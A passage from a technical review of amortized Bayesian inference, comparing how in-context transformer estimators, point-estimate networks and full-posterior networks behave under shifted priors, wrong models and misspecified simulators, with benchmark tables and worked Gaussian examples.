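on functions of smoothness β with $d$ inputs and $n$ examples, although nobody tells it which level it faces. They also prove that no estimator can have a faster rate, even one designed for the test distribution. With one input, ten times as many examples divide the error by about 6.3 when β is 2 and by 7.7 when it is 4.

The network can do this because the level of difficulty can be inferred from the context, so the posterior concentrates on the correct component of the mixture. Changing the mix is also a mild shift as measured by the chi-squared divergence, which their earlier bound uses. If training uses four levels equally often and testing uses only one, the divergence is at most 3, compared with about 7,900 for the Gaussian example with the prior mean moved from 0 to 3 and both priors cut off at ±8.

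The theorem also allows the functions within a level to change, provided the divergence stays below a fixed limit, but the network and its training set must grow with that limit. In a simulation with 30 examples and five inputs, Ma and colleagues drew some of each function's coefficients from 0 to 1, instead of from −1 to 1 as in training. The error still fell as smoothness increased, and it stayed close to the error without the shift. These coefficients were all within the training range, however, and Ma and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover test functions outside the training support. They suggest further training for such cases.

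### Supplying the prior as an input

Inferring a prior from the data requires many observations that share it. With a single small dataset, the most direct alternative is to give the network a description of the prior. *PriorGuide* (2025) describes two networks that accept one. The Amortized Conditioning Engine takes a histogram for each parameter, which can have any shape but can't express dependence between parameters. The Distribution Transformer takes the prior as a mixture of Gaussians and returns the posterior as another mixture. Both networks have to train on a wide range of possible priors.

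Ko and Domke's *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) gives the network the likelihood as well as the prior, so one network can handle models with different numbers of parameters and observations. Its accuracy was competitive with slower methods, but it returns a Gaussian approximation, which cannot represent two separate peaks.

*PriorGuide* takes a network trained under one prior and adapts its output at test time. The simplest way to do this is to weight each draw from the network's posterior by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. In the Gaussian example with four observations, moving the prior from $N(0,1)$ to $N(3,1)$ leaves the equivalent of about 17 independent draws per 100. Moving it to $N(10,1)$ leaves about two per billion, so reweighting is useful only for moderate changes.

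These interfaces are easy to test on a tractable problem. A network that receives $N(3,1)$ as its prior should return $0.8\bar y+0.6$ for the mean, and the tester can vary the prior while holding the data fixed.

Users often have related data but no formula for the prior. Zhu and colleagues designed their network for this case. Each training sequence began with 20 auxiliary datasets of 50 examples, followed by the target dataset whose outputs the network had to predict. A marker separated each dataset from the next. All 21 weight vectors in a sequence came from one eight-dimensional Gaussian prior. Every weight had the same mean μ, which was drawn uniformly from −8 to 8 for each sequence. A user changes the prior by changing the auxiliary datasets. In linear regression, 50 examples determine each weight vector almost exactly, so the 20 datasets give 160 nearly exact weights drawn from the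 prior, which locate μ to within about 0.08.

Four Bayesian methods served as references. Two used MCMC and two used stochastic variational inference (SVI), which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation and is faster but biased. One method of each kind received the true μ. The other, a hierarchical version, inferred μ from the same 20 datasets as the network, with the training range as its hyperprior. For logistic regression with 20 target observations, the table gives each method's KL divergence, in thousandths, from a much longer MCMC run that used the true μ.

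| Method | μ = 0 | μ = 4 | μ = 8 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, true μ | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| SVI, true μ | 1.66 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Hierarchical MCMC | 2.17 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 5.59 |
| Hierarchical SVI | 2.22 | 126.57 | 428.20 | 580.19 |
| Network with auxiliary data | 5.06 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 3.69 |
| Network without auxiliary data | 12.64 | 14.13 | 37.04 | 62.67 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because a large μ makes most outputs almost certain and therefore easier to predict. Within each column, the auxiliary data help a lot. Hierarchical SVI fails badly even though it has the right model, so beating it would be weak evidence that a network performs well.

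Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the network was treating all the examples as one large dataset. In the Gaussian example, if 20 auxiliary datasets of four observations average 3 and the target dataset averages 1.5, the correct estimate is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, whereas pooling everything gives about 2.9. To test the network, they fixed five target observations and varied the auxiliary data. Its predictions were much closer to those of MCMC with the true prior than to those of MCMC that assumed a single weight vector for all the data. Reordering the auxiliary datasets changed the predictions by only 0.0002 in symmetric KL divergence, compared with an error of 0.005.

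### Outside the range of training priors

At μ = 10, the network had a lower divergence than hierarchical MCMC (3.69 against 5.59). The sampler's estimate of μ cannot exceed 8, the edge of its hyperprior, but a network has no built-in limit. In the Gaussian example, a network could learn to add 0.2 times the average of the auxiliary data to $0.8\bar y$. This rule is very nearly optimal inside the range and is still right when the prior mean is 10. Hierarchical Bayes would add 1.6 instead of 2, which raises its error from 0.20 to 0.36.

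The network's advantage therefore comes from departing from exact Bayes under its training distribution. Training did not determine the network's behaviour at 10, and another network might have levelled off at 8 as well. A wider hyperprior would remove the sampler's handicap. The advantage did not appear in a harder test, where a random transformation bent the Gaussian prior into a spiral. With μ = 12, the network's divergence was 0.262 and hierarchical MCMC's was 0.246, a difference within the sampling error. The network took 6 milliseconds and the sampler more than four hours.

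A network trained with up to ten auxiliary datasets failed clearly when given more. Its divergence was 0.0014 with ten, but 0.029 with 15 and 0.032 with 20, several times the 0.0064 it had with only one. Hierarchical MCMC stayed at 0.0022. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the longer sequence. The Poisson transformers, which have no position encodings, stopped improving on long inputs but did not fail in this way. With a network like this one, a user who has 20 related datasets would do better to supply only ten.

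### Heavier tails

The next experiment varied the shape of the prior instead of its location. The weights came from Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails when their degrees of freedom ν are lower. Zhu and colleagues trained seven networks. They trained the first only on ν of about 20, where the distribution is close to a Gaussian. They trained each later network on the previous network's values of ν plus the next lower one, down to about 0.05. They then tested every network on every value of ν, with μ = 0.

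The network trained only on ν = 20 was accurate down to about ν = 2.7 but did badly at ν = 1 and below, where the prior has much heavier tails. At ν = 1, about 6% of weights lie more than 10 units from the centre, compared with about three in a billion at ν = 20. Networks had to be trained on heavier tails to be accurate there, and those trained on ν down to about 0.14 or lower were close to the reference at every ν.

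Hierarchical MCMC with the same ranges of ν in its hyperprior had almost the same pattern of successes and failures as the network. Zhu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the network learned hierarchical Bayesian inference. The match supports that view within the training range but is weaker evidence outside it, because any method fitted to moderate weights might fail on very large ones, and because the network and the sampler disagreed outside the range in the experiment on prior means. Hierarchical SVI gained little from a wider range of ν, so covering the right priors is not enough if the inference is poor.

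### A reversal on weather data

Real related datasets may not share a prior in any simple sense. Zhu and colleagues tested their method by having networks predict air temperatures over Central Europe from latitude, longitude, elevation and time. Each dataset contained 300 points from a small region over 18 hours. The auxiliary data were two more datasets from the same region at other times. Zhu and colleagues compared the standard network with a version that ignores the order of the auxiliary datasets.

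When training covered the whole of 2019, the auxiliary data helped. They lowered the standard network's log loss on new 2019 data from −2.02 to −2.33, and on 2020 data from −2.00 to −2.31. (Log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes, because a narrow distribution has a density above 1.)

A second experiment used the first half of 2019 for training, holding out the last two weeks for validation, and the second half for testing.

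| Network | Validation log loss | Test log loss | Test squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with auxiliary data | −2.06 | 7.13 | 1.254 |
| Order-free, with auxiliary data | −1.64 | −0.20 | 0.057 |
| Standard, without auxiliary data | −1.28 | −0.39 | 0.007 |
| Order-free, without auxiliary data | −0.94 | −0.58 | 0.041 |

The ranking by test log loss is the exact reverse of the ranking by validation loss, so choosing the network with the best validation loss would have meant choosing the one with the worst test log loss. That network's squared error exceeds 1, the variance of the training temperatures on this scale. If it reported about the same standard deviation everywhere, its log loss of 7.13 means that its typical error was almost four times that standard deviation.

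Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network relied on relations between the auxiliary and target datasets that held in the first half of the year but not in the second. The test times were also outside the training range, but this input shift can't be the whole explanation, because the same architecture without auxiliary data received equally unfamiliar target times and had a squared error of only 0.007. Validation probably missed the problem because late June is so close to the training period. Validating on data from several months later would have been a better guide to performance in autumn and winter. The exact posterior for real temperatures is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether exact Bayesian inference with the same assumptions would also have failed.

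## Point estimates and full posteriors compared under a wrong model

The weather experiment could not distinguish a poor network from a poor model, but a test with synthetic data and a deliberately wrong model can. *In-Context Parametric Inference*, a 2025 benchmark by Mittal, Bengio, Malkin and Lajoie, includes three such tests in a much larger comparison of networks that return one parameter value and networks that return a whole posterior. Its tables support a narrower claim than the abstract's conclusion that point estimates generally perform better.

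### The benchmark

Each task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian, the cluster means of a Gaussian mixture, the weights of a linear regression or classifier, or the weights of a small neural network used for regression or classification. There are 88 tasks, which differ in dimension, number of classes or clusters, and the network's depth and activation function. Sixty are neural network tasks. Only ten, the Gaussian means and linear regressions, have a closed-form posterior.

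Each of 36 tasks has its own learned estimator. The other 52 tasks share 18 estimators, which accept inputs of several dimensions and have the unused dimensions filled with zeros. Training each estimator with six random seeds gives 324 networks per method.

All eleven methods read a context of 64 to 128 observations with a transformer. Two return a point estimate, either the maximum-likelihood estimate or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the peak of the posterior. Six return a distribution and are trained with forward, reverse or symmetric KL. The distribution is either a Gaussian or a normalising flow, a flexible distribution made by passing Gaussian noise through invertible layers. The remaining three turn noise into posterior draws through many small steps, as diffusion models do. The baselines are draws from the prior, the exact posterior where it exists, gradient-based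 optimisation on each dataset, and two MCMC samplers.

### What each training objective needs

Write $p$ for the assumed model, $\chi$ for the process that generates the training datasets, $q$ for the network's posterior and $\hat\theta(D)$ for its point estimate. The main training losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward KL:}&\quad \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,D)\sim p}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid D)\big],\\
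\text{reverse KL:}&\quad \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\chi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log q(\theta\mid D)-\log p(D\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta)\big],\\
\text{maximum likelihood:}&\quad \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\chi}\big[-\log p(D\mid\hat\theta(D))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The MAP loss subtracts $\log p(\hat\theta)$ from the negative log-likelihood, and symmetric KL weights forward and reverse KL equally. Forward KL requires the parameter that generated each dataset, so the datasets have to come from the assumed model. Reverse KL and the point losses require only datasets and a computable likelihood. An estimator can therefore train with these losses on data from the test process, even when that process has no parameter θ.

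Changing $\chi$ in the reverse loss does not change its target. In the Gaussian example with four observations, suppose the training datasets come from the prior $N(3,1)$ but the loss still contains $N(0,1)$. Reverse KL still gives a posterior mean of $0.8\bar y$, whereas forward KL gives $0.8\bar y+0.6$ when trained on parameters drawn from $N(3,1)$ and datasets simulated from them. Training on the test process therefore makes a reverse-KL network approximate the assumed model's posterior more accurately where the test data lie, whether or not that model is correct. This posterior still has a meaning when the model is wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes the posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem that does not require the model to be correct, and for a single dataset the reverse-KL loss is such a problem.

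The two KL directions also lead to different widths. Ko and Domke note that the two directions can produce different approximations even within the Gaussian family. Suppose a badly trained network returns a mean of zero for every dataset in the Gaussian example, with one fixed variance. Forward KL compares the output with the true θ, so the best variance is the average squared error of that mean, which is 1. Reverse KL doesn't use the true θ, and its best variance is the exact posterior's 0.2 however wrong the mean is. A 90% interval contains θ 90% of the time with the forward KL variance, but only 54% of the time with the reverse KL variance.

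### Results when the model is right

The benchmark's headline result counts how often each method did best across the 88 tasks, judged by the loss or accuracy of averaged predictions. The table shows some of the underlying results. The first five rows come from networks that accept several dimensions. The last three come from networks trained for one task each, with two hidden layers in the assumed model. Regression and Gaussian-mean results are squared losses, and classification results are accuracies.

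| Task | Best point network | Best posterior network | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, 100 dimensions | 102.60 | 102.66 | 100.88 |
| Linear regression, 100 inputs | 31.2 | 27.9 | 13.2 |
| Network regression, 50 inputs | 285.7 | 267.9 | 285.6 |
| Linear classification, 100 inputs | 72.3% | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Network classification, 50 inputs | 76.3% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| ReLU regression, 25 inputs | 1,899 | 1,736 | 1,703 |
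| Tanh classification, 2 inputs, 5 classes | 89.0% | 64.7% | 88.5% |
| ReLU classification, 2 inputs, 5 classes | 93.9% | 79.7% | 94.0% |

Posterior networks lead in three of the first five rows, and the point networks' leads in the other two are smaller than the variation between seeds. The point networks are far ahead only in the last two rows, where the task is to find the weights of a deeper classifier. The count doesn't reflect the size of each lead, and it depends heavily on neural network classification, which makes up 40 of the 88 tasks.

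Point networks are also unreliable on the deeper classifiers. With tanh units, 25 inputs and five classes, the maximum-likelihood network was 40.2% accurate, but the MAP network was only 20.0% accurate, which is chance level.

Linear regression with 100 inputs is the most informative case because its posterior is known. With one network per task, the exact posterior scored 14.5, the best learned posterior 22.9 and the point estimates about 28. This ranking is the opposite of the headline result, and every learned estimator scored far from the exact posterior.

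This gap is weak evidence about whether point estimates or posteriors are the better idea. The exact posterior here is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and a perfect MAP network would match the exact posterior's loss of about 14. The trained network's loss was twice that. The maximum-likelihood network has no unique target for many contexts, because the model has 101 unknowns, counting the intercept, and more than half of the possible context sizes are smaller than that. Differences between the learned methods on this task therefore mostly reflect how well each one trained.

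### Posteriors with many peaks

Swapping a neural network's hidden units, or reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, leaves its predictions unchanged. A single layer of 32 tanh units therefore has about $10^{45}$ equivalent arrangements for each setting of the weights. A point estimator needs to find only one of them, while a method that estimates the full posterior has to cover them all.

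Forward KL with a Gaussian output fails here even with perfect training. The Gaussian prior gives equal probability to both signs, so the exact posterior mean of each weight into or out of a tanh unit is zero, whatever the data. The best Gaussian under forward KL has that mean, and draws from it behave like untrained random networks. Consistent with this, *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, the companion paper by Mittal and colleagues, reports an expected loss of 31.35 for forward KL and 31.45 for draws from the prior, using one input and one layer of tanh units. Reverse KL, which can fit a single mode of the posterior, had an expected loss of 0.41.

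Mittal, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the many redundant peaks may be a more fundamental obstacle for Bayesian modelling. However, the peaks are an obstacle to describing the weights, not to Bayesian prediction, because all equivalent arrangements of the weights give the same predictive distribution. A prior-data fitted network returns this distribution directly.

Whether a missing peak counts as an error depends on the measure. For mixtures of two clusters in five dimensions, the companion paper's normalising flows had a lower predictive loss with reverse KL than with forward KL (0.47 against 0.62), but a larger Wasserstein distance from MCMC draws (3.00 against 1.20). Because the cluster labels can swap, the posterior has two matching peaks. An output that reproduced one peak perfectly and missed the other would have an average distance of about 3.01, almost exactly the reverse-KL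 score. The missing peak doesn't matter for predicting new observations, but it does matter for judging how certain the parameters are.

### Width and predictive loss

Predictive loss can also hide a posterior that is much too narrow. The benchmark's expected loss minus its loss of averaged predictions is the variance of the predictions across posterior draws. If the posterior is exact and the model is right, this variance should equal the mean squared error of the averaged prediction minus the observation noise, because the true parameter is distributed like one more posterior draw. The following figures are calculated from the two losses on 100-input linear regression, for networks that accept several dimensions, assuming 25 draws per dataset as in the companion paper.

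| Method | Loss of averaged prediction | Variance across draws | Squared error of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Gaussian | 33.4 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| Symmetric KL, Gaussian | 30.9 | 3.6 | 30.5 |
| Reverse KL, Gaussian | 31.3 | 1.3 | 31.0 |
| Flow matching (a diffusion-type method) | 27.9 | 25.1 | 26.7 |
| MAP | 31.2 | 0 | 31.0 |

The forward-KL network predicts slightly worse than the reverse-KL network, but its predicted uncertainty matches its error almost exactly, while the reverse-KL network's variance is about 25 times too small. *IV-ICL* (2026), which estimates causal effects with a learned posterior, uses forward KL because it prevents overly narrow posteriors.

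The reverse-KL result has two causes. First, the loss does not widen the posterior to allow for the network's own mistakes, as in the example with a mean stuck at zero. Second, the benchmark's Gaussians ignore correlations between weights. Under reverse KL, the best such Gaussian gives each weight the variance it would have if all the other weights were known. On this problem, the total variance of a prediction is then about 0.3, versus roughly 13 under the exact posterior.

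A benchmark that scores the shape of the posterior can therefore give a different result. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) train a flow on simulated data and conclude that transformers can infer full posteriors for generalised linear models and latent factor models. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* reports that they compared the network's samples with those of standard Bayesian methods, using C2ST and Wasserstein distance among other measures, and that the network often stayed close to the Bayesian baseline under distribution shift. The two conclusions are compatible, because a network can approximate a posterior well on moderate problems and still predict worse than a point estimate with a deep classifier.

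### Three regressions with the wrong model

In the wrong-model tests, each network assumes one kind of function and receives data from another. All three have a single input. In the first, the model is a one-layer tanh network and the data come from straight lines. The second fits a straight line to curves generated by tanh networks, and the third fits a tanh network to smooth curves from a Gaussian process. (The benchmark's main table swaps the labels for the training and test processes, but its appendix has them right.)

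The table gives the loss of averaged predictions. "Test process" marks networks trained on datasets from the process that generated the test data. The last row is calculated from the average of the squared outputs.

| Method | Tanh model, linear data | Linear model, tanh data | Tanh model, Gaussian-process data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Gaussian | 2.618 | 2.042 | 1.216 |
| Forward KL, flow | 0.657 | 1.691 | 0.563 |
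| Symmetric KL, flow | 0.277 | 1.403 | 0.043 |
| Reverse KL, flow | 0.276 | 1.445 | 0.045 |
| Reverse KL, flow, test process | 0.269 | 1.220 | 0.026 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.399 | 1.525 | 0.027 |
| Maximum likelihood, test process | 0.382 | 1.227 | 0.002 |
| MAP | 0.267 | 1.541 | 0.025 |
| MAP, test process | 0.263 | 1.225 | 0.014 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.25 | 15.8 | 0.7 |

Among networks trained only on the assumed model, MAP has the lowest loss in the first and third columns. The model is only mildly wrong in both, because a tanh network with 32 units can closely approximate a straight line or a smooth curve. In the second column, the only one where no parameter value fits well, the symmetric-KL flow has a lower loss than both point estimates.

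The loss in that column can also be split into noise, model error and network error. The companion paper reports a loss of 1.213 for direct optimisation on each dataset and about 1.217 for MCMC, both using the straight-line model. Of this, 0.25 is noise and the remaining 0.96 or so comes from fitting lines to curves. Anything above 1.22 is the network's own error, which ranges from about 0.2 for the symmetric-KL flow to 0.8 for the forward-KL Gaussian. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for learned posteriors, also separates model error from network error, explaining that a converged MCMC sampler returns the assumed model's posterior even if that model is poor, while a network can drift away from it. Training on the test process removed nearly all of the network's error but did not reduce the model's.

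*Learning to Infer* (2026) proves a bound with a similar structure for one kind of learned estimator. For $n$ observations and $K$ candidate models, the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one is at most

$$\min_k\Big\{\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_{k,\theta_k^*})+\frac{d_k\log n}{2n}+C\tau_k^2\Big\}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log K+d_{\max}}{n}}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the true distribution, $\theta_k^*$ is the parameter in model $k$ closest to it, $d_k$ is the number of parameters in model $k$, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest $d_k$. The term $\tau_k$ measures how far the estimator is from $\theta_k^*$ after a single correction step. More observations shrink the second and last terms, but the first, which is the error from using the wrong model, does not depend on $n$. The constant $C$ has no stated value, so the bound explains the floor in the second column but does not predict the drift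 above it.

The drift probably comes more from unfamiliar data than from the wrong function class. The squared outputs of the tanh curves average about 16, compared with 2.25 for the linear training data, so the second test also changes the scale of the targets. A fourth test, in the companion paper, avoids this by applying the linear model to the Gaussian-process curves, whose squared outputs average only 0.7. The model is still wrong, since a straight line leaves more than a third of the curves' variance unexplained. Yet the scores were close, at 0.270 for forward KL, 0.269 for reverse KL and 0.263 for direct optimisation. A test of a wrong function class should therefore match the scale of the outputs first.

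The third column shows that point estimates can score better than full posteriors when the assumed noise level is wrong. The Gaussian-process data are almost noise-free, but the model assumes a noise variance of 0.25. An accurate posterior for that model stays wide, and the companion paper's MCMC draws had expected losses of 0.022 and 0.090. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior, and a wrong value for a constant noise variance does not move its optimum. The maximum-likelihood estimator had a loss of 0.002 after training on the test process. A better point estimate under this model is therefore not evidence that the posterior networks computed their posteriors badly.

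### Why the two papers' forward-KL figures differ

For the third test, the companion paper reports a forward-KL loss of 14.73 and the benchmark's main table reports 1.22. Both used a transformer with a Gaussian output. The companion paper scores each draw separately, while the benchmark averages the predictions before scoring them. The benchmark's appendix gives the expected loss as 14.67, so the twelvefold difference comes almost entirely from the choice of loss.

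| Method, Gaussian output | Expected loss | Loss of averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 14.67 | 1.22 |
| Reverse KL | 0.157 | 0.052 |
| Ratio | 93 | 23 |

The lower figure comes from averaging nearly random tanh networks, which gives a prediction close to zero, rather than from the forward-KL network having learned a useful average. With 25 draws, the two losses imply a variance of about 14 and a loss of 0.65 for the central prediction, close to the 0.7 for always predicting zero. The reported 1.22 is higher only because averaging 25 draws does not remove all of the variance. In the first test, forward KL also does worse than predicting zero, with a loss of 2.62 against 2.25.

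These two tests cannot support the companion paper's conclusion that forward KL transfers poorly to data from outside the assumed model, because the same kind of network had already failed on data from its own model. The linear model gives a fairer comparison because forward KL works there in distribution. On tanh data, the benchmark's expected loss for Gaussian outputs was 2.39 for both forward and reverse KL, with wide variation between seeds. Reverse KL has an advantage when it trains on the test process, which lowers its loss to 1.23.

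### Is training on the test process still an out-of-distribution test?

When a network has trained on datasets from the test process, the test data are in-distribution and only the assumed model is still wrong. The "test process" rows measure how well a network can learn the posterior or best fit of a wrong model, while the other rows measure robustness to a change of process. A ranking that mixes the two unfairly favors reverse KL and point estimation, because they were trained with information that forward KL did not have.

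Obtaining this information also takes many datasets. The companion paper trained its linear-regression networks for 50,000 steps with 128 new datasets at each step, or 6.4 million in total. A hospital or laboratory with many similar datasets might have a few thousand. Someone with a single dataset could still minimise the reverse-KL loss on it, but that is ordinary variational inference, without amortisation across datasets.

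If so many datasets are available and the goal is prediction, keeping the wrong model is hard to justify, because a prior-data fitted network could train on the same datasets without assuming that model. On one-input tanh data, an MCMC sampler with the right model had an expected loss of 0.30, far below the 1.22 of a straight line. Training a wrong model on the test process makes more sense when the user needs its parameters, such as an average slope.

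Forward-KL methods can also make some use of real data. *Inferring Optical Tissue Properties from Photoplethysmography using Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2025) trains one network on simulations to infer θ from a simulated signal, and a second on unlabelled real data to map a real signal to a simulated one. Chaining them gives a posterior for real signals. The method assumes that the difference between real and simulated signals does not depend on θ, which the unlabelled data cannot confirm.

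Ko and Domke offer a correction that needs no extra datasets. They draw from the network's posterior and weight each draw by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the network's density. This moves the answer towards the assumed model's exact posterior, so it can reduce drift but cannot correct a wrong model. It works only if the network's draws cover that posterior, so forward KL suits it better than reverse KL, which gives narrow outputs.

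### Real tables

The benchmark's last test applies networks trained only on simulated data to nine regression and 13 classification tables from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. The tables include data on concrete strength, wine quality and diabetes. Each network receives part of a table as context and predicts the rest, with five-fold cross-validation.

| Method | Linear regression | Network regression | Linear classification | Network classification |
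|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.19 | 7.88 | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| MAP | 7.18 | 7.71 | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Forward KL, Gaussian | 7.91 | 17.18 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Reverse KL, Gaussian | 7.68 | 7.80 | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Symmetric KL, flow | 7.48 | 9.76 | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Denoising energy matching | 6.09 | 12.36 | 82.9% | 74.9% |

Denoising energy matching is a diffusion method that trains on the posterior's density instead of on simulated parameters. It leads in both linear columns, while the symmetric-KL flow leads in network classification. A point estimate comes first only in network regression, by 0.09, well within the variation between seeds. The point networks are still more consistent than any single posterior method, which is a practical advantage.

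The only baseline for these results is the prior, which is a weak one. Its two losses imply that always predicting zero would score about 11.3 on the regression tables. The benchmark does not report least squares or a separately fitted classifier, so a reader cannot tell how much of the remaining error is due to the networks. On the 13 classification tables, always choosing the more common class in each table would be right about 75% of the time. Forward KL is less accurate than that in both columns, and maximum likelihood is only one to four points more accurate.

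The companion paper used networks' outputs on such tables as starting points for further optimisation. Optimisation converged faster from these outputs than from random draws from the prior, but no faster than from Xavier initialisation, a standard way to scale random weights to a network's size. Mittal and colleagues consider the second comparison unfair because Xavier initialisation amounts to a different prior. But a user who only wants a well-fitted model can use Xavier initialisation without a trained estimator.

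## Posterior estimates from a wrong simulator

Every model in the last section had a likelihood that a program could evaluate, but many scientific models exist only as simulators, programs that turn parameters into artificial data. Running a simulator is easy, but calculating the probability of an observed dataset would mean adding up the probabilities of every random path that could have produced it. Neural posterior estimation suits these models because training with forward KL requires only simulated pairs of parameters and data.

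Scientists usually combine a summary network, which compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers called summaries, with an inference network, which turns the summaries into posterior draws. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of reaction times in more than a million datasets, for which MCMC would have taken years.

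Both networks learn only from simulations and then receive real data, which may differ from every simulation because simulators leave things out. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) separates network error from model error, as the last section did. The network's estimate may differ from the exact posterior because the network has to extrapolate, and the exact posterior can itself mislead if the simulator is wrong.

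### Three targets

Suppose a sensor measures an unknown θ with unit Gaussian noise, the prior is $N(0,1)$ and the true value is 1. The sensor sticks on a tenth of its readings and reports 10, but the simulator does not model this fault. Of 20 readings, two are stuck and the other 18 average 1.

An estimate could have any of three targets. The first is the exact posterior under the wrong simulator, which has a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The second is the best-fitting parameter, 1.9, which brings the simulator closest to the real process in KL divergence. The third is the true parameter, which is 1.

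| Estimate | Value | Distance from exact posterior mean | Distance from best fit | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior mean | 1.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Sample mean | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Posterior mean without the stuck readings | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each of the three estimates is best on a different target. More data would worsen the conflict, because the exact posterior would narrow around 1.9 and put even less probability on the true value.

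The best fit also depends on how we measure closeness. Matching the median of the readings instead of their mean gives about 1.14. In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023) define a wrong simulator by the smallest distance, over all parameter values, between the simulated and real distributions of the summaries. A Gaussian simulator can match the mean and variance of skewed data but not the skewness, so whether it counts as wrong under this definition depends on the choice of summaries.

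The parameter θ has a true value only if it refers to something outside the simulator, as it does for the sensor. The curves given to the linear model in the last section had a best-fitting line but no true slope.

### The Gaussian-means benchmark

Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to estimate the two means μ of a two-dimensional Gaussian from 100 observations, and measured how the error grows as the data move away from the simulator. They trained the networks on the process in the first row of this table and tested them on all four processes, increasing each shift in steps.

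| Test process | Prior on the means | Each observation |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | $N(0,I)$ | $N(\mu,I)$ |
| Wrong prior | $N(\mu_0,\tau_0 I)$ | $N(\mu,I)$ |
| Wrong variance | $N(0,I)$ | $N(\mu,\tau I)$ |
| Contamination | $N(0,I)$ | From a Beta(2,5) distribution with probability ε, otherwise $N(\mu,I)$ |

The score was the root mean squared difference between the network's posterior mean and the analytic one. It was low without a shift and generally grew with the size of each shift. A wrong prior adds little error to exact Bayesian inference here, because with 100 observations the exact posterior mean is 100/101 of the sample mean. Moving the prior mean from 0 to 3 raises the exact posterior mean's expected squared error per coordinate only from 0.0099 to 0.0108. The large errors under a wrong prior therefore came from the networks.

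Under the other two shifts, a wrong variance and contamination, the networks stayed fairly accurate with two summaries, the fewest that can carry two means, but had larger errors with four. This is probably because two summaries have room only for the sample means, which are all that the exact posterior uses. Extra summaries can also respond to the spread of the data, and the inference network then receives values unlike those it was trained on.

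An estimate can have a low error on this benchmark and still be far from the true means. If Beta(2,5) values, which average 0.29, replace half the observations and a true mean is 2, the exact posterior mean is about 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A network that reproduced this posterior would have a perfect score, even though the true mean is almost nine standard deviations from the posterior mean.

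### A sampler with the same wrong model

An MCMC reference for this kind of test has to use the same wrong model as the network. Schmitt and colleagues compared a network with MCMC in this way on a model of quick two-way decisions, in which evidence builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. The model has five parameters, including the non-decision time, a fixed delay in every response.

They replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses or a mixture, and compared 4,000 draws from the network with 4,000 from Stan, a standard MCMC program. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of draws $z$ and $z^*$ and a function $k$ that measures how similar two points are,

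$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z^*,z^{*\prime})]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,z^*)],$$

where primes mark a second, independent draw from the same set. With a suitable $k$, it is zero only if the two distributions agree. The last column applies the same distance to the summaries of test and training data.

| Contamination | Network against sampler | Test summaries against training summaries |
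|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The wrong model cannot explain why the network and the sampler disagree, because both used it. But the sampler's posterior is not the truth about the person either. Under this model no response can be faster than the non-decision time, so a single fast guess restricts the exact posterior for that time to values below the guess's response time, even if the person's true non-decision time is longer. A network whose estimate was unaffected by the guess might therefore be more accurate about the person but score worse against the sampler.

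### A warning test based on summaries

The last column of that table is the basis of a warning test that needs neither the true parameters nor the exact posterior. During training, Schmitt and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard Gaussian distribution. At test time, they calculate the MMD between the summaries of the real datasets and those of simulated ones. They repeat the calculation with simulated datasets in place of the real ones to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. The test raises an alarm if the distance for the real datasets exceeds 95% of the distances for the simulated ones.

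On the Gaussian benchmark, the test detected every wrong prior. The minimal set of two summaries gave better estimates than four summaries did, but the test missed changes in variance that it caught with four. The results for contamination with two summaries are less clear, because the text says the distance did not rise, while a figure caption describes the contamination as detectable. If the summaries are the sample means, contaminating half the observations would halve their spread across datasets, which a test on many datasets should detect. Quadrupling the noise variance, however, would change the variance of the sample means only from 1.01 to 1.04.

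A wrong variance that the test misses can still do harm. If the real variance is 4, the exact posterior under the simulator keeps its standard deviation of 0.10 while the typical error doubles to 0.20, so its 90% intervals contain the truth only 59% of the time. The user would then be badly overconfident even if the network matched this posterior perfectly and the test detected no problem.

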